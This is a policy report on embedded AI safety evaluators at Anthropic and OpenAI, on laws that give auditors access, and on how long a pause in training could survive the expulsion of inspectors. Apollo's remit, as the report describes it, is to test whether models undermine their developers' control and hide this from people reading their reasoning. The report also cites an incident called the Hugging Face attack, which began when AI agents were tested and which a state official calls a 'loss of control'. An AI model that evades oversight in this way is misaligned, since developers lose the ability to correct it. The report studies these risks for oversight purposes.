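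The evaluators can enforce these conditions only by turning down work, and a company can then look for a less demanding evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without common standards, companies could control the access evaluators depend on. This would give companies influence over the reports even without a right to edit them.

### Anthropic's evaluators

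Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

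Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR has said its report will describe the limits on its access, so it could presumably disclose a refusal to grant access.

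There is some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this with a private version of the same report. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This criticism is mild, so it reveals little about how Anthropic would react to a damaging one. Brinsa also objects that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence for it.

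Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic can also presumably dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

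METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but SecureBio also knows that its next assignment could depend on whether Anthropic likes this review.

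#### Faculty's other business with Anthropic

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty is to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

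Accenture also has a large commercial alliance with Anthropic. eWEEK's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported that the companies had set up a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training. Anthropic says the two are also developing products together for heavily regulated industries. In a job advertisement, Anthropic describes Accenture as a customer, a sales partner, and a channel for reaching business clients.

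Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which owns Faculty, may well pass, since it is one of the world's largest professional services firms and Anthropic is only one of its partners. But Accenture makes money from work with Anthropic's models, so a damning report by Faculty could hurt its sales. A stricter test would be whether the evaluator or any of its owners would lose money if the findings were bad. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports.

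METR is in a stronger financial position. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to lose an assignment. But it still depends on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw that access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

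Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

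According to the terms in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports with its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to give this confirmation, called an attestation, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but readers wouldn't learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

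OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo altogether because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company has agreed not to withhold data just because it might look bad. That promise is hard to check, because Apollo can't judge the reason for withholding a document it hasn't seen.

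The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

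Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but it is still awkward for an auditor to inspect a company that might buy it.

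The table compares the terms. The company chose the evaluator in every case. It is mostly unclear who pays for the work and how much notice either side must give to end it.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Length | What the company controls in the report | May the evaluator disclose limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Apparently open-ended | Redactions in predefined categories | Yes, and it may dispute redactions |
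| Anthropic, SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | One review | Approval before publication | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Faculty | Under negotiation in October | Unclear | Under negotiation in October | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Four months | Redaction of confidential information, attestation of what staff say | Yes |
| OpenAI, METR | Models and records from one large training run | Unclear | Redaction of confidential information | Major redactions, at least |
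| OpenAI, Transluce | Alignment tests, selected models, some researchers | Six weeks | No publication about internal-only models | Major redactions, at least |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

#### Does this match Altman's promise?

Many researchers think the agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

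Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI entered them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

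Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI's evaluators may see more of its unreleased models than any outsiders before them, yet still have much less access than an employee. An employee can overhear a worrying conversation and ask about it, while Apollo's team must mostly know in advance what to ask and whom to ask. Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to what both companies promised in September.

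### The dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with staff was already sensitive at OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

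OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly what else they did.

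Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have a legal reason to keep the details private, and the three former employees can only report what someone told them. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI said in a statement on X that it remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It signed an agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had wanted.

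Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with an evaluator could become more cautious about what they say. The evaluators' letter asked for protection from retaliation, but a clause that protects only the evaluators wouldn't help the staff they need to question. A stronger agreement would let employees speak to evaluators privately and require someone outside the company to review any dismissal connected with such a conversation.

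### Exclusion without a refusal

As of late November 2026, no AI company appears to have openly removed an embedded evaluator, but the oldest of these arrangements is only weeks old. Evaluators have more often lost access to information in less public ways.

A company can define an evaluator's task so narrowly that it excludes the important question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. The report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader who saw only that METR had reviewed the report could easily overestimate how much METR had checked.

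Auditors can also get access too late or in the wrong form. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they knew of, but the institute could not confirm or contradict this.

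The Hugging Face investigation is the best-documented example of late access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the investigators received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, and the delay may have been an honest mistake. But they noticed the missing transcripts because the gaps were visible, and they might not have noticed if a whole category of records had been missing.

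OpenAI also redacted information from the evaluators' report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. More worryingly, they acknowledged that they drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A company may therefore not need a veto, because evaluators who want to be invited back already have reason to be careful.

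Exclusion is hardest to recognise when a company simply doesn't renew an auditor's assignment. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI will end after four months and Transluce's after six weeks. If OpenAI doesn't renew them, outsiders won't know whether the project was finished, the two sides disagreed about scope, or the evaluators had found something embarrassing. A contract could require the company to announce a decision not to renew, and let the evaluator publish its own account. Apollo negotiated the right to explain limits, which is a start, but it would also need to keep that right after its assignment ends.

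### Could any of these evaluators verify a training pause?

No current arrangement could verify a training pause, because evaluators are brought in to assess models and the risks of developing them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of advanced models that confirm or add evidence for claims about their safety. An evaluator can do this with a sample of models and records, but verifying a pause means showing that a training run did not happen, which requires accounting for all the company's chips.

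METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to that of an inspector checking a pause. If Anthropic announced a pause, six people with employee-level access would have a good chance of noticing a training run that occupied thousands of chips and many of Anthropic's staff for weeks. Their access is much like the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposed in August, although six people could read only a small part of the record.

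They might have trouble measuring a run, however. One method uses the formula

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a model uses 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the run takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below a cap of 10²⁵. An inspector who knew only the total number of parameters would get 9 × 10²⁵ and accuse the company of exceeding the cap ninefold. The number of active parameters is part of the architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR. METR could instead multiply chip-hours by the chips' speed, but it would need complete job logs and some way to check them. Anthropic also rents much of its computing from cloud companies. Their records would be a useful independent check, but METR's agreement doesn't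 cover them.

OpenAI's evaluators would be in a weaker position. METR's first assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, so METR could learn a lot about that run without learning anything about others. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. A four-month assignment leaves eight months of the year uncovered, during which 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 84% of the highest proposed cap and 840 times the lowest.

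A foreign government would have further reasons for doubt. Chinese officials would be relying on METR, an American organisation that the inspected company had chosen and whose report the company could redact. American regulators might trust METR more, but they would still have no guarantee that METR could stay.

METR's agreement with Anthropic could be a starting point for the domestic part of an inspected pause. METR would need the complete job logs, the number of active parameters in each model, an inventory of owned and rented chips, and the right to tell a government immediately if it lost access. Anthropic could grant most of this by contract now, but the cloud companies would also have to open their records, and each of Anthropic's competitors would have to sign a similar agreement.

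## What does the law do when an auditor is shut out?

A company that shuts out an auditor faces at most a fine under the AI laws that the European Union and American states have enacted so far, and none of those laws appears to make it stop training. Financial law is tougher. A listed company that loses its auditor must tell investors within days and find another, and the United States got its inspectors into Chinese audit firms by threatening to bar the firms' clients from American stock markets.

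### China and the American audit regulator

A company that sells shares to the American public must file financial statements audited by an outside accountant, as Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* explains. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accountants. Its inspectors pick some of an accounting firm's past audits and read the working papers to see whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

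For most of its history, the PCAOB couldn't inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chinese law required companies to keep records of their Chinese business inside the country, according to The Accountant, and laws on state secrets and national security limited foreign access to auditors' working papers. The PCAOB left the firms on its register anyway, so Chinese companies kept raising money from Americans with audits that no American inspector had checked.

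The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act (HFCAA) of December 2020 penalizes companies listed in the US if their auditors can't be fully inspected. Congress passed it eight months after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Under the act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting the audit firms there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then requires companies that use those firms to make extra disclosures, and bans trading in their shares after a waiting period, originally three consecutive years. Lack of access is enough to trigger these penalties, so the PCAOB doesn't have to show that any company's accounts are false.

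The PCAOB (2021) made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021. The Chinese authorities signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022, according to the National Law Review. More than 30 PCAOB staff then worked in Hong Kong from September to November, as CFO Dive reports, and inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They tested three conditions:

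- The PCAOB alone chose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine.
- Inspectors saw complete working papers, without redactions, and could keep what they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB (2022) announced that China had met all three requirements, and withdrew its earlier determinations. In reports published in May 2023, its inspectors found that in seven of the eight audits the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

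After the news of access, SEC commissioner Jaime Lizárraga urged Congress to cut the waiting period to two years, according to Sherry (2022). Congress did so two weeks later, in a spending law of 29 December. The 2022 determination had reset the waiting period, but the PCAOB reassesses access every year, as CCH explains, so a new refusal would start it again.

Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that hundreds of Chinese companies had faced delisting. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted 252 Chinese companies on the main American exchanges in January 2023. Together they were worth about $1 trillion, though some used auditors outside China.

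The PCAOB has since used its access to punish firms as well as inspect them. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong firm over audits of Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*. But American officials suspect China may be gaming the agreement. The SEC's chair told senators in February that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was really "robust", as reported in Roland (2026), *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*.

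### When a listed company dismisses its auditor

An American listed company that dismisses its auditor must file a public notice within four business days. The notice must disclose any recent disagreement over accounting or the scope of the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned in its report. The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter.

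The company still needs an audit opinion for its next annual report. The SEC generally won't accept an audit report in which the auditor declines to give an opinion because the company withheld evidence. If the company can't find an auditor willing to sign, its accounts will be late and the stock exchange can begin to delist it.

Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI servers, went through most of this in 2024. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October, writing that it could no longer rely on what the company's managers told it. Super Micro disclosed the resignation six days later, and its shares fell by about a third that day. It hired another auditor and filed its overdue accounts on the last day Nasdaq allowed. A committee set up by the board found no evidence of misconduct by managers, so losing an auditor doesn't prove wrongdoing, just as expelling nuclear inspectors doesn't.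 But the disclosure let investors judge the resignation for themselves.

These rules cover only the auditors of a company's accounts, so an AI company can still let an evaluator's assignment lapse without explanation. Legislators could require the same notice and letter for AI evaluators with little added burden. The rule would work even if the evaluator had agreed to keep the company's secrets, because the evaluator need only state in the letter whether the company's explanation is fair.

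### Europe's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the right to examine general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

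Article 101 makes refusal an offence, whatever the evaluation would have found. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, or withholds access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could arguably use this power against a provider that refused an evaluation. If the provider ignored that request too, it would face another fine with the same ceiling.

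The EU's AI Act would be a weak basis for enforcing a training pause because it mainly regulates products. Article 2 exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap. Passing that threshold brings additional safety duties, but the provider may keep training.

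Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. An evaluator who didn't get them could complain to the Commission, but only the Commission has the right to demand access under Article 92.

### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

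According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also sets rules for the auditor's access, so a developer could presumably break it by withholding records as well as by not hiring an auditor. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and describes no power to halt training.

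New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has the same penalties but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If a company in New York shut out an evaluator, the evaluator would have no right of access to enforce.

California's current law doesn't require audits either, but it lets some employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for raising concerns, as Wilson Sonsini points out. The law protects reports to the authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act on them. It probably doesn't protect talking to an outside evaluator, which is what two of the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they were punished for.

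Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors directly. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would then have gained some protection from lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer that shut out its certifier would have lost the protection but could have gone on training. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. This might have made it harder for companies to pick a friendly auditor, but it would not have given any auditor a right to enter.

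### The bills in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, so a developer could use a hundred times the compute that MIRI's proposed cap allows in a run without coming under the bill.

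Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and have revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor would have a right to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result.

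The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, describing any material limit on its access. Under the contracts that AI companies signed in 2026, evaluators had to negotiate for the right to report such limits, and the company usually saw the report before any official did.

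A developer that refused to give the verification organisation access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which may be the stronger threat because a court can punish executives who defy the order.

Even so, refusal alone wouldn't stop training. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development only on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary determination would allow an order of up to 45 days, and a full finding would allow a renewable order of 90 days. A company that defied the order would risk fines of up to $10 million a day, and those responsible would risk up to ten years in prison. But an auditor who had been locked out would have little evidence that a model posed such a risk. The bill would also forbid federal officials, including the president, from restricting a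 model on that ground by any other means.

The bill has no rule on dismissing a verification organisation. A developer could presumably replace a strict one with a more lenient one from the licensed list without giving a reason, unless the Commerce Department wrote a rule against it. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing institute AVERI, has suggested a system in which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. A company would then benefit much less from dismissing an auditor, because it couldn't choose the next one.

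Developers could also limit a verification organisation's access on security grounds, so long as the limits were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Better technology could make some limits harder to justify. In a pilot published in August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on encrypted hardware meant to hide AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The two sides couldn't inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped certify the hardware. The method suits tests of a finished model, but it wouldn't help an auditor who needed to read job logs or question staff.

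As introduced, the bill would override state laws on third-party audits, apparently including Illinois's. In November Trahan released an outline that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and wants to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a stronger version, though President Trump could veto it.

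#### Two bills with stronger threats

A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to the trading ban on Chinese companies. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme, and nobody could release an advanced model whose developer had not complied. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty as $1 million a day. A developer that refused could still train the model and use it in-house.

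The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the order would follow a serious incident, not a refusal to admit an auditor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

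| Law or bill | Who may examine the developer | Maximum penalty for refusing | Does refusal stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission or its experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | None for refusing an auditor | No |
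| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Certifier, if the developer wants one | Loss of legal protection | No |
| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | Nobody new | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditor, plus a licensed organisation for the largest | $1 million a day and an injunction | Only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Department of Energy | $1 million a day and no release | No |

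### What refusal would cost

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year, a round number chosen for illustration. It earns about $55 million a day.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the European Commission access | $600 million | 11 days |
| Breaking the Illinois audit rules once | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| Refusing a verification organisation for a year (FRONTIER Act) | $365 million | 7 days |
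| Defying an emergency order for a year (FRONTIER Act) | $3.65 billion | 67 days |

The Illinois fine is too small to influence a company of this size, although a lawsuit by the state would bring bad publicity. The European maximum is more serious. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost the developer $4.8 million a day, or about $1.4 billion for the 290 days a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take. A fine of $600 million would add 43% to that. A company might still pay it if it expected the model to earn several billion dollars, or if it was hiding something that would cost more to reveal.

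The Commission might also fine the developer less than the maximum, since it has to weigh how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. But a company that kept refusing could presumably face further fines, and some of its customers might leave once the refusal became public. The 3% is therefore only a rough guide to what refusal would cost, though a rich company could choose to pay it.

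### Why the trading ban worked

The PCAOB credits its access in China to the HFCAA, which it says sent the message that access to American capital markets is "a privilege and not a right". The PCAOB has an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. China had kept the inspectors out for well over a decade, then signed an agreement 20 months after the act became law and eight months after the first determination.

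The threat was strong partly because the companies couldn't pay to avoid the ban. They would have lost their American shareholders, and the Chinese government would have had to explain to its own businesses why withholding auditors' files was worth that loss. The threat was also credible, because once the PCAOB determined that it lacked access, the law set the waiting period and required the ban. Nobody had to accuse China of fraud or vote on a punishment. By contrast, the European Commission has discretion at every stage, as the IAEA's Board does under paragraph 19.

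China also found a way to protect some of its secrets. Two weeks before it signed the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their auditors' files were probably among the most sensitive. An AI developer might do something similar by moving a secret project to an affiliate or a country outside the regulator's reach. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending, which would make it harder for a developer to escape the law by splitting itself up, but no harder to escape by moving work abroad.

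The European Commission could try to close the European market to a developer that refused an evaluation, and the Risk Evaluation Act would close the American one. Losing these markets would matter a great deal to a company that depends on selling access to its models. But Chinese companies needed investors to benefit from their listings, whereas a developer can train a model without customers and use it privately for its own research.

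A threat against training would have to involve something that training uses, such as chips, electricity or rented computing. The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of such a threat, because it would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. But the registration would only cover ownership and contact details, and the fine for lacking one would be $10,000 a day. Congress could make an up-to-date audit a condition of registration, raise the fine, and forbid cloud companies to rent chips to an unregistered developer. A developer that refused an audit would then lose much of its computing, unless it owned its chips.

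The waiting period would also have to be far shorter than the PCAOB's. Two years without inspection may be tolerable for company accounts, because inspectors can still read the working papers later, but a large cluster can exceed the lowest proposed cap within days.

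## Can a pause outlast the loss of its inspectors?

A pause can outlast its inspectors only if someone can stop the chips they were monitoring before those chips finish a forbidden training run. If inspectors left a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents still running, the owner could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and one of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed cap, in about 290 days. Judging by past cases, governments would probably be too slow to prevent the smaller run, but they might prevent the larger one, especially if they had agreed on a response beforehand.

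### Breakout time for training

| Chips left at the site | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

These times assume 40% utilisation and that the owner has the data and software ready. In 1998 the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq 46 days after it ended cooperation with inspectors, and 100,000 chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council 43 days after its inspectors left at the end of 2002, but took 14 months to report Iran after the 2025 law suspending cooperation. None of these steps got the inspectors back in, so stopping a training run could take longer.

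A state that expelled inspectors from the whole country could also link several sites. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million frontier chips to China. If each chip matched an H100 and they all worked well together, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days.

William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. He argues that it would be hard for anyone to do this while pretending to use the chips for something else. His argument applies only to secret violations, and an owner who has expelled the inspectors no longer needs to hide how the chips are used.

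*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit according to the desired breakout time. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The post recommends that a pause keep everyone two to three years away from dangerous AI abilities, because estimates are uncertain and a planned three years might turn out to be one. Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or destroying the weights of the strongest models. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a breakout time of two years would limit an owner to about 40,000 linked H100s, and three years to about 26,000.

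Destroying weights would achieve less than the post suggests. By its own estimate, models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind the leading ones, so a violator could start from a downloaded model. Inspectors also couldn't be sure that the owner had destroyed every copy of the weights.

### When exclusion pays

A simple rule shows how breakout time and penalties work together. Let B be what the host gains by finishing the run, compared with staying in the agreement, and p the chance that it finishes before a response stops it. C is the certain cost of excluding inspectors, and L is the further loss if the run is stopped. Exclusion pays if

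pB > C + (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > (C + L) ÷ (B + L).

To link p to the speed of the response, suppose the chance of a response is the same every day, with an average wait of m days. A run of t days then finishes before the response with probability p = e^(−t/m). The table uses B = 100 and 100,000 chips. All the values are illustrative.

| C | L | Exclusion pays if p exceeds | Slowest average response that deters a 10²⁶ run | Slowest average response that deters a 10²⁷ run |
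|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.33 | 26 days | 263 days |
| 20 | 50 | 0.47 | 38 days | 380 days |
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 42 days | 418 days |
| 20 | 100 | 0.60 | 57 days | 567 days |

If governments took 46 days on average to respond, they would deter the larger run in every row of the table but the smaller run only in the last row. If they took 14 months on average, they would deter the larger run only in the last row and would never deter the smaller one. With a million chips, all the response times in the table would be a tenth as long.

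A cost the host is certain to bear (C) deters it more than an equal loss it suffers only if somebody stops it (L). In the first row, one extra unit of C raises the required p 1.5 times as much as one extra unit of L.

The rule is too optimistic in treating a stopped run as worthless, because the host could copy the latest snapshot of the model before anyone intervened. If a stopped run kept a quarter of its value on average, the required p in the first row would fall from 0.33 to 0.20.

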